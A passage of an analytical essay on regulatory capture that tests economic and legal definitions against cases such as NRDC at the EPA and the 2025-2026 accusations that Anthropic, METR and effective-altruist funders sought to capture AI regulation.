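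The available evidence only partly supported tripartism. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found that it prevented fewer injuries where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that poor enforcement may have led workers to complain more, and that filing complaints is a very weak form of participation. Joseph Rees's study of joint safety committees found that workers and managers solved most problems without difficulty, but that workers sometimes gave way to managers when they disagreed. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that weak and disorganised groups are a bigger obstacle than zealous ones. They describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical.

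Ayres and Braithwaite's safeguards fit unions much better than organisations funded by philanthropy. Workers can vote out a safety representative who takes extreme positions or makes a bad deal. Many policy nonprofits have no voting members, and their leaders depend on a few foundations for money. Ayres and Braithwaite say governments should refuse power to groups that are "not democratically constituted", and warn that leaders can serve outside interests instead of their members. By that standard, a research group with one main funder might supply useful information to a regulator, but it would have a weak claim to a seat in negotiations or the power to sue.

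### What one large donor changes

Philanthropy also weakens the argument that advocates can't organise. That argument relies on Olson's collective action problem, in which a cause with many mildly interested supporters raises little money. For example, a $50 million safety campaign might have a million supporters who each value its success at $100. Success is worth $100 million to them together, but each can see that their own gift would make no difference. A single donor who values success at $60 million would pay for the whole campaign.

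Olson's own theory allows for this. He writes that when members of a group differ greatly in how much they want something, the member who wants it most has an incentive to pay for some of it alone, and the rest benefit for free. He calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small". Moskovitz and Tuna's support for AI safety through Coefficient Giving fits this description well. A handful of foundations is also small enough to bargain and coordinate, much like the large firms in a concentrated industry. Olson also notes that social pressure and rewards can hold small groups together, which could apply to a close-knit movement such as effective altruism.

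Stigler's account of politics also does not depend on profit. He thought that the political system carries out "many strongly felt preferences of minorities" while ignoring the weak preferences of everyone else. People who believe that AI could kill them have a strongly felt preference. A donor may even be willing to outspend a company, because a rational company will not spend more on a rule than it expects to earn from it, while a donor is limited only by wealth and conviction.

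Regulated companies and philanthropic funders still differ in some ways. A company that wins a rent can use it to pay for more lobbying, while a foundation that wins a safety rule doesn't get its money back. Stigler says that parties need votes as well as resources, and a rich donor has only one vote. Companies also have more private information, although funders can narrow the gap by paying for independent researchers.

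Advocates probably differ most from Stigler's industries in the opposition they face. Those industries succeeded because the people who paid for their privileges hardly noticed, and his theory predicts more trouble for a group whose opponents are few, rich and organised. For example, states with many livestock were later to license veterinarians, who serve livestock farmers. Advocates of strict AI rules face some of the world's richest companies, which would notice any large cost immediately. These advocates would have an easier time with a rule that large companies accepted and whose costs fell on small developers or users, who are scattered like the people Stigler described.

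These differences are good reasons to suspect firms first, and the research on rulemaking mostly supports doing so. But a few very large gifts to advocates could shrink firms' advantage in money and organisation, so the differences don't justify making industry influence part of the definition of capture.

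## The view that ideological groups can capture regulators too

People who think ideological groups can capture regulators usually point to the environmental movement, and conservative critics of AI safety philanthropy now make a similar argument.

### The Competitive Enterprise Institute's argument

*Old and New Capture*, Shapiro's contribution to a sixteen-part series on the law blog RegBlog, describes two kinds of regulatory capture, and campaign groups fit neither. In the familiar kind, regulators are co-opted by the businesses or special interests "they are supposed to regulate". In the "new capture", budget cuts and procedural demands keep willing regulators from doing their work.

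The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank that has taken money from fossil fuel companies, replied that almost all the contributors had treated industry as the only threat. CEI's *Dear RegBlog* gives the example of the Obama-era EPA's dealings with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group.

NRDC had revenues of $130 million a year and assets of more than $300 million, so CEI rejects the idea that green groups are outmatched by industry. NRDC's lobbying arm also encouraged donors to give directly to candidates, and CEI believes this giving bought access. Obama appointed many NRDC officials to the EPA, and the group negotiated energy-efficiency standards directly with the Department of Energy. According to a *New York Times* report that CEI cites, three NRDC lobbyists wrote the "blueprint" for Obama's main climate rule. CEI concludes that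 NRDC "checks off all the boxes for regulatory capture".

CEI expects readers to object that NRDC is selfless. It answers that influence brings in donations, since a group can hardly have a better fundraising pitch than credit for the EPA's most important rule. It also argues that NRDC ranks one value too high. Environmental policy usually has to balance economic progress against environmental protection, and CEI thinks most Americans care about both, whereas NRDC would make global warming the world's first priority. As an example of the result, CEI cites a rule on mercury from power plants, which it says cost $10 billion a year and protected hardly anyone.

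Advocates who gain money by winning resemble firms only loosely. NRDC has no shareholders, and a defeat can also raise donations if it alarms supporters. If the resemblance were close, a separate idea of ideological capture would be unnecessary. The complaint about values doesn't depend on money, because a group of unpaid volunteers could do the same damage if officials adopted its priorities in place of the public's.

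CEI can easily show intent, because NRDC campaigned openly for the rules it wanted. It has much less evidence that the rules went against the public interest. It doesn't measure how Americans would weigh environmental protection against its cost. Carpenter and Moss cite a 2011 Harris poll in which 68% favoured stricter regulation of air and water pollution, though such a general question doesn't show how much people would pay. Access doesn't prove influence either, since Obama may have hired NRDC staff because he already wanted strong climate rules.

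CEI also bets that policy groups now capture agencies more often than industry does, though it admits that "there's no empirical data". It finds it telling that no post in the series gave an example of capture by industry, but Shapiro did note that people have often attributed the failures of the Interstate Commerce Commission of the 1950s to capture.

In its 2026 complaint about AI safety groups, the Foundation for Freedom Online also infers control over policy from connections in government, and the same evidence is missing.

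### Definitions that leave room for advocates

Several definitions of capture already cover groups other than regulated firms. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the economic research, defines capture narrowly as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies that supervise them, and broadly as special interests influencing state intervention of any kind. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, a later survey, also credits him with a broad meaning of economic regulation that covers all state intervention in the economy. Under the broad definition of capture, a group with no profit at stake can be a captor if its cause counts as a special interest. The drawback is that this definition doesn't require anyone to be worse off, so it would also include a charity that wins a good law with a good argument.

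The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) prefers the term "policy capture", which its *Preventing Policy Capture* (2017) applies when public decisions are "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest towards a specific interest". This definition is similar to Carpenter and Moss's, but it covers any specific interest rather than only the regulated industry, and it doesn't require intent. A group motivated by conviction rather than profit can therefore capture policy if its influence repeatedly directs decisions away from the public interest. One of the OECD's four remedies is to involve "stakeholders with diverging interests", so an advocacy group might capture policy in one case and help prevent capture in another.

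A later OECD glossary defines capture more loosely, as any situation in which decisions "mainly reflect the interests of a narrow interest group", and no longer mentions the public interest. By this definition, a law to compensate the victims of a poisoned water supply would be capture even if nearly everyone supported it, because it mainly serves a narrow group.

According to *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014), the regulation scholars Michael Levine and Jennifer Forrence proposed in 1990 that capture exists when self-interested regulators choose policies that an informed public would not support. Such a public might approve a strict rule it had never asked for, or turn against a popular one after learning its drawbacks. This test is difficult to apply because the informed public is imaginary, so someone has to estimate what it would support.

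Levine and Forrence's definition of capture depends on the official's motive rather than the group's. It could cover an official who favours a campaign group because she hopes to work there, even though the group makes no profit, but not one who favours it because she believes in the cause. Movements win people over mainly through belief, so the definition would miss many of the cases that worry CEI.

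| Definition | Must the public lose? | Must the group intend the shift? | Does conviction without profit qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and Moss | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to their footnote on activists |
| Dal Bó, broad sense | No | No | Yes |
| OECD, 2017 | Yes | No | Yes |
| OECD, later glossary | No | No | Yes, if the group is narrow |
| Levine and Forrence, as Kwak reports them | Yes, in the judgment of an informed public | No | Yes for the group, but the official must be self-interested |

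Most of these definitions include advocates by requiring less proof. Carpenter and Moss's is the only one in the table that requires proof of both harm and intent, so a critic who meets it has shown much more than one who meets a looser definition.

### A model with more than one interest group

Economists have also included non-industry groups in formal models of capture. Laffont and Tirole's 1988 working paper *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a version of which was published in 1991, describes a firm and a group of environmentalists who both try to influence the same agency.

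In the model, Congress pays a monopoly to produce something essential, such as electricity. Congress wants to pay no more than necessary, but it doesn't know whether the firm's technology is cheap or expensive to run. The agency sometimes finds out. It can't forge evidence, but it can hide what it has learned, and either group may reward it for doing so. A reward worth $1 to the agency costs the group 1 + *λ* dollars. *λ* (lambda) reflects the difficulty of organising and the risks of paying an official, so a better-organised group has a lower *λ*.

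The firm wants secrecy because it can then pass off cheap technology as expensive. Let *e* be the effort an expensive firm must make to bring its costs down to the target, and let *ψ*(*e*) (psi) be what that effort costs its managers. If the cheap technology has an advantage of *d*, a firm that has it can hit the same target with effort *e* − *d*. Congress pays for the full effort, and the firm keeps the difference as rent:

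rent = *ψ*(*e*) − *ψ*(*e* − *d*)

Suppose that effort costs *e*²/2, the cheap firm's advantage is 2 and the expensive firm must make an effort of 4. Congress pays 8 for that effort, but the cheap firm needs an effort of only 2, which costs it 2, so it keeps 6. If *λ* is 1, the firm could spend all 6 on a reward worth 3 to the agency. Congress can prevent the deal by paying the agency a bonus of 3 for telling the truth.

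The environmentalists, for a different reason, want the agency to keep quiet when it discovers that the technology is expensive. If Congress doesn't know this, it limits the rent by demanding less effort from an expensive firm than it otherwise would. The firm's costs are then higher, so it produces less and pollutes less.

Bonuses for honesty cost public money, so Congress also tries to make secrecy less valuable. When it is uninformed, it orders more output than before, closer to what it orders from a firm it knows to be expensive. With more units to produce, each saving per unit matters more, so Congress demands more effort from the expensive firm. In the example, raising that effort from 4 to 5 raises the payment to 12.5 and the cheap firm's cost to 4.5, so the cheap firm's rent grows from 6 to 8.

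The firm earns more when the environmentalists are better organised. Laffont and Tirole call the firm and the environmentalists "objective accomplices", because both benefit when Congress is uninformed. A group's power can even hurt the group, since Congress changes the policy to guard against that power.

This result complicates Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal to use advocates as a counterweight to firms. Two groups that want opposite things from a rule may still both want the agency to hide the same kind of information, so their pressures add up. But the result depends on the details. If Congress can do without the product, it may respond to stronger environmentalists by closing expensive plants, and the firm's rent disappears. If the environmentalists want the firm to clean up its emissions instead of producing less, they have no power in the model, because they are better off when Congress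 knows the facts.

The environmentalists in the model live near the plant and suffer from its pollution, so they have a material stake. The algebra would be the same if the pollution merely offended their consciences. But Congress counts their losses as part of public welfare, and they do harm only by getting the agency to conceal information. CEI, by contrast, accuses NRDC of persuading the agency to weigh values wrongly. Laffont and Tirole show that a group outside the industry can distort regulation, but their model doesn't cover a group that is sincerely mistaken about the public interest.

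### Ideology in the Senate

In *Capture and Ideology in the Economic Theory of Politics* (1984), economists Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan tested whether conviction affects policy by studying how American senators voted on rules for coal strip mining. They began with the economic interests in each state, such as those of coal producers and consumers, then added each senator's rating from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, as a measure of ideology.

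The ratings made the votes much easier to predict. A senator might hold green views only because the state's voters do, so Kalt and Zupan also removed the part of the rating that the state's characteristics explained. The remainder still helped predict the votes. They concluded that theories which treat politicians as narrowly selfish predict legislation poorly.

The remaining part of the rating may still reflect local interests that the economists failed to measure. Even if it measures the senators' convictions, voters may have elected them for those convictions, and an outside group need not have instilled them. The study gives good reason to doubt that money explains all regulation, but to show capture, a critic would have to trace an official's belief to a group's efforts.

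### Cultural capture

James Kwak, a law professor, studied how an outside group can shape what officials believe, using American bank regulation before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In one case, a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the lawsuit, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that supported the bank's position. Twenty-five states backed the customer, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. Although decisions like this look like capture, Kwak points out that officials could plausibly defend many of them at the time, for example by arguing that uniform rules would make credit cheaper. He adds that many regulators seem to have sincerely believed free financial markets were good for the public.

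Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for influence that works through "shared but not explicitly stated understandings about the world". Officials lean toward people they see as members of their own group, people of high status, and people they know. Kwak calls these channels identity, status and relationships. None of these channels requires the group that benefits to make a profit.

#### Identity

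In the experiments Kwak reviews, researchers divided strangers into groups at random or by some trivial trait. People gave more money to members of their own group and trusted them more. How an official sees her job has a similar effect. If she sees herself as a guardian of efficient markets, she will be more open to a bank's argument than if she sees herself as a defender of the little guy, even if she wants ordinary people to be better off in both cases. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. One of its executives introduced himself to an employee of a bank regulator, whom he mistook for a member of the bureau's team. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

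Kwak suggests that identity may favor environmental groups over industry at the EPA. He quotes two legal scholars who think people who seek work there probably hold strong views about the environment. Such staff may therefore see an environmental campaigner as one of their own and a company lawyer as an outsider. Other scholars he cites doubt this and think agency staff care more about their careers, good work and professional norms. The same question would arise if a new AI office hired many of its staff from the effective altruism movement.

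#### Status

People also defer to high-status people on matters where their status is irrelevant. In one experiment, researchers awarded some participants a star, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, and other players then offered them more money in a bargaining game. Kwak mentions a society in which people listen more to great turtle hunters than to others on public affairs.

Banks had wealth, glamour and the support of several Nobel Prize winners in economics. The laureates' support mattered when regulators had to choose between an old rule for measuring risk, which everyone knew was crude, and a new mathematical model they might not understand. A movement can have that kind of prestige without being rich. For instance, officials who listen to a celebrated computer scientist about how an AI system could fail may give the same weight to the scientist's opinion on how to write a licensing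 law.

#### Relationships

Most people find it hard to act against someone they know and like. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman attended a meeting with senior Treasury officials in 2009 and left more sympathetic to them. "I have been corrupted, a little," he wrote, though Kwak notes that the guests got nothing of material value except cookies. Social pressure is stronger when people meet often. In a study of supermarket cashiers, a cashier's speed depended on the productivity of the colleagues behind her, but only if they often worked the same shifts.

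Groups that can keep visiting officials for years have an advantage in building relationships with them. Hundreds of progressive organisations joined the public debate over American financial reform in 2009 and 2010, but they couldn't keep up once agencies began writing the detailed rules. The head of one agency estimated that more than 90% of its 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations. A philanthropic funder can give a cause the staying power those organisations lacked by paying for permanent staff in the capital. Kwak thinks the large campaign groups may already be on a more equal footing with industry in some areas of environmental policy.

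#### Proving it

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where an issue is complicated and the agency has few people to work on it, which fairly describes most AI regulation. But he concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that it decided the outcome. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a blog post about the chapter, Kwak (2013) recalls that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". A bank's influence is easier to detect, because it would be odd if a sincere official's beliefs always raised the bank's profits. A movement asks for what it believes in, so an official it has captured will make the same decisions as one who independently agrees with it.

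Carpenter and Moss apply the same tests to cultural capture as to any other kind. A change in the intellectual climate can alter regulation, but they count it as capture only if the change harms the public and firms deliberately brought it about "for their own private benefit". A foundation that pays to draw people into a field means to change how officials think, so a critic could probably show intent. Private benefit would be harder to show, since a sincere foundation doesn't expect any. The critic would have to rely on Carpenter and Moss's footnote about activists and treat the cause itself as the special interest.

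### Abolitionists, churches and think tanks

One objection is that defining capture as strong conviction plus access is so wide that it includes some of the most admired movements in history. The American abolitionists were a minority with intense convictions and rich backers, among them the merchants Arthur and Lewis Tappan, and they eventually had powerful allies in Congress. Churches have lobbied governments about alcohol, gambling and the treatment of the poor. The definition could also cover CEI, which campaigns against regulation out of conviction and whose director of environmental policy, Myron Ebell, led Donald Trump's transition team for the EPA in 2016.

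Requiring harm to the public excludes some of these cases, but only once it is decided who counts as the public. In the 1830s most American voters would have rejected immediate abolition, so abolitionists were working against the public interest if majority support is the test. The test gives a better answer if the public includes enslaved people, who had no vote. Supporters and opponents of churches and free-market institutes disagree about whether these groups harm the public.

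A better reply is to examine how officials reached their decision. In *Regulatory Capture*, Hempling (2014), a lawyer and adviser on public utilities, considers a regulator captured when he is constantly "persuaded based on a persuader's identity rather than an argument's merits". Hempling classes bribery as corruption, not capture. He describes captured regulators as passive and incurious, reacting to other people's proposals instead of setting their own priorities. He has electric companies in mind, but his test would apply equally well to a persuader who earns nothing.

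This test distinguishes persuading an agency from replacing its judgment. A persuaded agency has checked the argument and could have refused, whereas an agency whose judgment has been replaced accepts the group's conclusion as its own. To tell which has happened, an investigator could ask whether officials tested the group's figures, listened to its opponents and ever turned it down, and whether they would have accepted the same argument from a stranger.

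The abolitionists mostly count as persuaders. They debated their opponents in public for decades, and the legislators who eventually voted with them did so on the record. A church that convinces an official that gambling ruins families has also persuaded him, but if he simply follows his bishop's instructions, the church has replaced his judgment. Similarly, a think tank that drafts a rule replaces officials' judgment if they sign it unread, but not if they examine it first. NRDC's "blueprint" is therefore weak evidence of capture by itself, because the EPA might have copied it or might have tested it, estimated its costs and rewritten it.

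Baxter, a law professor and former bank executive, reaches a similar position in *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, writing about financial regulation. He describes capture as one interest group among many having "seized control of the umpires". He thinks regulators need close contact with the people they regulate, but that problems begin when one legitimate party's influence becomes disproportionate. He also suggests that American finance is hard to capture completely because its several regulators have different and sometimes opposing missions. An advocacy group with allies in one agency would face the same obstacle wherever another agency had a say.

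Hempling's test is too broad on its own. He locates capture in the regulator's attitude, so a lazy agency might count as captured by a group that only sent in a report, or because it deferred to a group that happened to be right. Combined with Carpenter and Moss's requirements, the test is much stricter. The group must have worked to change the rule, officials must have deferred without checking, and the public must be worse off.

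No official can verify everything, and Kwak accepts that the support of respected academics may be a fair guide to whether a theory is correct. An agency that relies on outside experts keeps its own judgment if it has a way to find out when they are wrong, such as its own technical staff or advisers from rival camps.

Hempling's test works least well when members of a movement become officials themselves. Appointees who already share the movement's beliefs are using their own judgment, so they would not count as captured under it even if they did everything their former colleagues wanted. If an elected president chose them for those beliefs, voters can punish the president for the results. Voters have much less control over officials who reach their posts through a private network, so the case for calling it capture is stronger there.

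## The view that capture is a hostile name for ordinary influence

Sceptics argue that people call appointments, lobbying and expert advice "capture" only when their opponents are better at them. They see nothing sinister in officials who reach their posts through a movement's network. American presidents fill about 4,000 posts with people they trust, and campaign groups, think tanks and companies all try to supply candidates. The Constitution protects the right to petition the government, which includes lobbying, and agencies that lack expertise have to seek outside advice.

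Engstrom (2013), a legal scholar, comes close to this view after reviewing the research. He sees little solid evidence that industries capture agencies for material gain, since scattered interests often do well and concentrated ones often lose, "sometimes spectacularly". Capture through ideas is no easier to prove, because it starts to resemble "the marketplace of ideas", where some ideas win and others don't. Almost anyone can also present a policy as good for the public. But the comparison with a market holds only if officials hear from competing advocates, and an agency that has listened to one movement for years may never have heard the best case against that movement's views.

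### Becker's contest between pressure groups

Economists can describe influence without first deciding who deserves to win. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, Becker (1983) treats politics as a contest in which some groups press for subsidies and others press against the taxes that pay for them. The result depends on how efficiently each group produces pressure, how much influence extra pressure brings, how many people are in each group, and the policy's deadweight cost, which is value that nobody receives, such as the income lost when a tax discourages people from working. When deadweight cost rises, subsidized groups gain less for each dollar that taxed groups lose, so subsidized groups press less hard and taxed groups press harder.

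A small example, simpler than Becker's own algebra, shows the effect. Suppose a subsidy of up to $100 million is at stake. If its supporters spend *x* on pressure and its opponents spend *y*, the government grants a share of *x*/(*x* + *y*). Let *c* be the waste on each side, so that every dollar of subsidy costs opponents 1 + *c* and gives supporters 1 − *c*. If both sides spend until another dollar would no longer pay for itself, the share granted is:

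*x*/(*x* + *y*) = (1 − *c*)/2

| Waste (*c*) | Supporters spend | Opponents spend | Subsidy granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25.0 million | $25.0 million | $50 million |
| 0.2 | $19.2 million | $28.8 million | $40 million |
| 0.3 | $15.9 million | $29.6 million | $35 million |
| −0.2 | $28.8 million | $19.2 million | $60 million |

Negative waste, as in the last row, means that the policy creates value, as when a rule prevents more harm than it costs. Supporters then have more to gain than opponents have to lose, so they press harder. Becker concludes that the same competition leads governments both to correct market failures and to favour the powerful.

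Safety campaigners and AI companies would be two more pressure groups in this model, which sets no point where pressure becomes capture. A foundation that pays for lobbyists helps its side produce pressure more efficiently, much as a trade association does for its members.

But how efficiently each side spends can matter more than how wasteful the policy is. Suppose *c* is 0.2 but the opponents are scattered, so that each dollar they spend has only a quarter of the effect. The subsidy rises from $40 million to about $73 million, although the policy is as wasteful as before. A group may therefore win because its policy is good or because its opponents are badly organised, and we can't tell which from the victory alone. A large donor makes this even harder to judge, because the donor's spending reflects how much the donor cares, which may be far more or less than the people affected by the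 rule do.

Groups may not want the least wasteful policy. *Inefficient Redistribution*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues that farmers may prefer price subsidies to less wasteful help because subsidies keep people in farming, which preserves the numbers farmers need to win the next subsidy. By the same logic, people who test AI systems for a living might prefer a law requiring permanent inspections to a cheaper one that made inspections unnecessary.

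### Why losers see capture

Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, tested whether interest groups apply the word "capture" consistently, using a sample of 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents. (Guidance documents explain how an agency interprets its rules and usually aren't binding.) Scholars have tried for years to measure capture objectively, and Yackee thinks they have failed because the usual definition depends on values. So she gave interest groups that had taken part in the rulemakings a common definition and asked whether they thought capture had occurred.

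Groups in the same rulemaking still disagreed about whether industry had captured it. Those that got less of what they wanted were more likely to say it had. Yackee had predicted this from research on self-serving bias, people's tendency to take credit for their successes and blame their failures on something else. A group that loses can protect its pride by deciding that the process was unfair. Yackee also suggests that groups may use the accusation to discredit a rule they dislike, and she warns officials to expect it when they reject a group's advice.

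Another explanation is that some of the losers were right about capture. Suppose 20 groups win and 20 lose, and 10 of the losers lost because a company had captured the agency. If everyone reports honestly, half of the losers and none of the winners will allege capture, and that difference would look like bias.

The disagreements within a single rulemaking are better evidence of bias, but they aren't conclusive either, because one group may know about a private meeting that another doesn't. A sharper test would be whether companies allege capture after losing to a patients' group. Capture in its usual sense favours the regulated industry, so companies that did this would probably be misusing the word.

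Yackee measured opinions about capture, so her results can't show how often anyone captured the FDA. They also cover only groups that took part in that one agency's rulemaking. People who comment on regulation from outside may behave differently, though they also seem to use the word readily. In *The limits of regulatory capture*, Heims (2025) traced how British regulators dealt with payment protection insurance, which banks sold with loans in what became one of the largest mis-selling scandals on record. Heims argues that people invoke capture too easily when a regulator fails.

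### The accusation in AI policy

Reporters were already recording the charge against AI safety groups in 2023. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described critics in Washington who feared that effective altruism's funders in the technology industry were promoting safety rules out of self-interest, to restrict access to AI and protect the leading companies from competition. The movement's mostly white and privileged membership also aroused suspicion, particularly among Black lawmakers worried about the harm that existing AI systems can do to marginalised communities.

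The economist Robin Hanson gave Politico a less cynical explanation. He said many effective altruists think that "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer", so they aren't eager to reduce concentration in the industry. If he is right, the leading companies would profit from a sincere belief. That could still satisfy the intent part of Carpenter and Moss's third test, since the advocates would want a market with few companies. But the critics were complaining about rules that advocates were promoting, so they couldn't show the shift in policy that the second test requires.

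In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that the company Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Clark had described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025), and the essay called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

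Sacks was a venture capitalist as well as an official, and investors in young companies have reason to dislike rules that only large companies can easily afford to follow. His charge fits even the narrowest definition of capture, because Anthropic is a company that the rules would constrain. In two sentences he named a culprit, a motive and a harm, but he didn't say how he would measure the public interest beyond the health of start-ups, and offered no evidence that state legislators had acted because of Anthropic.

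Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture*". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge and stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance, Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). Agreement with the administration is a weak defence, because a company that wanted to shape regulation would try to be on good terms with the government.

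By early 2026 critics were also targeting advocacy groups. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan article, attacked Humans First, a group that seeks conservative support for AI safety rules. It predicted that institutions with "no meaningful conservative or even libertarian representation" would write and enforce those rules. This at least implies a standard, fair representation of political camps, but that is different from the public interest, and a prediction can't show that policy has changed. The Bull Moose Project, a campaign group, claimed that effective altruist groups had spent $6 billion entirely in support of Democrats and left-wing causes. That is close to the total Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes, so the claim is plausible only if global health charities count as a left-wing cause.

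#### September 2026

The attacks intensified after 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI. Amodei then promised in an essay to give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access to Anthropic as employees have. Within days, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini also quotes two officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous".

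In the remarks Forlini quotes, no official mentions capture or identifies a rule that advocates had changed, so the remarks provide no evidence for any of the three tests. Forlini reports that the administration was trying to prevent AI regulation because it feared losing ground to China and thought a slowdown could bring down the stock market. Yackee's account of sore losers doesn't fit these officials well, because they ran the government and were getting the policy they wanted. They seem to have been trying to discredit rules before anyone could pass them.

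Commentators outside the government argued the point more fully. In a post on X, Bass (2026) accused Anthropic of building a "regulatory capture machine". According to Bass, Moskovitz put Anthropic shares, now worth more than $7.7 billion, into a foundation called Good Ventures, which funds METR and groups that publicise the dangers of AI. Anthropic's growth would therefore finance both the alarm about AI and the inspectors meant to respond to it. Bass concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

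METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs, as Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). That doesn't fully answer Bass, because a foundation that owns Anthropic shares isn't a frontier lab. But "payroll" suggests that Anthropic decides whether METR gets paid, and in Bass's account the foundation decides that. Even if every connection he describes were real, Bass would have shown a motive but no change in any rule.

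The Foundation for Freedom Online came closer to naming a rule when it objected to growing pressure for a federal law that would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. A critic could test that proposal by asking what the inspections would prevent and what they would cost, but much of the foundation's article is about who the evaluators are. The foundation points out that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR's tests of AI models are accurate.

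In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI developer Ben Goertzel (2026) attacks the campaign around Coxon, not a regulation. He accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", but argues that an organised ideological group planned the publicity. Both could easily be true, since campaigns of every kind plan their publicity, and a sceptic of the capture label would call this a good example of ordinary influence.

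#### Who spread the attacks

The critics also had some organised help. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X. He identified dozens of accounts that had promoted the attacks and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some criticised METR, and others argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but posts making each of them rose sharply right after Coxon resigned.

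Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political allies. They included Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of the industry's political advocacy. Other frequent posters had no known ties to the industry. A few were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as industry hype.

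Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies, so he is also a party to the dispute. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, but he complains that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much". The timing of the posts can't prove coordination, because Coxon's announcement had 173 million views by late September and would have drawn a surge of replies whether or not anyone organised them. A matching count of the accounts that promoted Coxon's warning would show whether the safety side was any less organised.

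Safety advocates have made similar charges against their opponents. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), Johnston pointed to suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and asked whether someone was paying them. This is an accusation of hidden lobbying rather than capture, and similar wording doesn't prove payment.

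Wei and colleagues used the word "capture" about industry in their study at RAND. The Foundation for Freedom Online describes RAND as a collaborator of METR. The study defined the word and described how companies gain influence, which is more than most accusers do. Most of its experts didn't think capture had happened yet.

### Whether close ties are always harmful

Some legal scholars question whether capture has to be bad. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, calls the term a "boo-word" and a "discussion ender", because people who hear that an industry has captured an agency assume the results must be bad. She uses it to mean an extremely close relationship between regulators and industry, and acknowledges that nongovernmental organisations can capture regulators too. She wants researchers to find out when such closeness helps the public and when it does harm.

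Reiss's main example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American air travel. Since 1975 the FAA has let airlines and their staff report safety problems in return for a promise not to punish them, except in narrow circumstances such as criminal behaviour. In 2001 it adopted a rule against using the reports to punish anyone or releasing them to outsiders. A cynic would call this capture, since airlines escape penalties for breaking the rules, but the programmes produced about 900,000 reports, with information officials couldn't have obtained any other way. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1960s. Reiss doesn't credit the programmes with that decline, because many other things changed, but she thinks the close relationship between the FAA and the airlines certainly did no harm overall and may have helped.

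An FAA inspector reported cracks in Southwest Airlines planes as early as 2003. The agency did not act because its principal maintenance inspector was close to the airline's senior managers. FAA staff let Southwest keep flying the planes and told it when inspections were coming.

Reiss concludes that capture differs from healthy collaboration only in degree or in its results. Carpenter and Moss would not call a close relationship capture unless it turned regulation away from the public interest. They disagree mostly about words, since Reiss acknowledges that close ties can lead to terrible outcomes and denies only that the ties alone prove harm. Close ties between campaigners and officials can also lead to harm without proving it. An official who knows a campaigner well may hear about a danger sooner, or may stop asking whether the campaigner exaggerates.

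David Thaw makes a related argument in *Enlightened Regulatory Capture* (2014). Using the example of healthcare cybersecurity, he argues that regulators drew on the expertise of private groups to serve public goals.

Wansley's *Virtuous Capture* goes further and recommends capture as a strategy. When powerful companies block a justified regulation, he proposes laws that strengthen other groups that would profit from the regulation in the long run, such as insurers, which pay fewer claims when cars are safer. He argues that changes in the balance between interest groups led to rules on climate change, air bags and toxic waste that powerful industries had previously blocked. Although the strongest groups are wealthy "repeat players" that can accept short-term losses for long-term gains, he thinks they often fail to stop laws that strengthen other groups early on because they don't see the threat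 coming.

A funder who supports a new profession of AI evaluators could be following this strategy, whether on purpose or not. The evaluators would earn their living from compulsory inspections and would lobby to keep them. The Foundation for Freedom Online fears something very similar. Wansley would approve only if the inspections were justified, and the two sides disagree about whether they would be.

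### When a self-serving accusation is true

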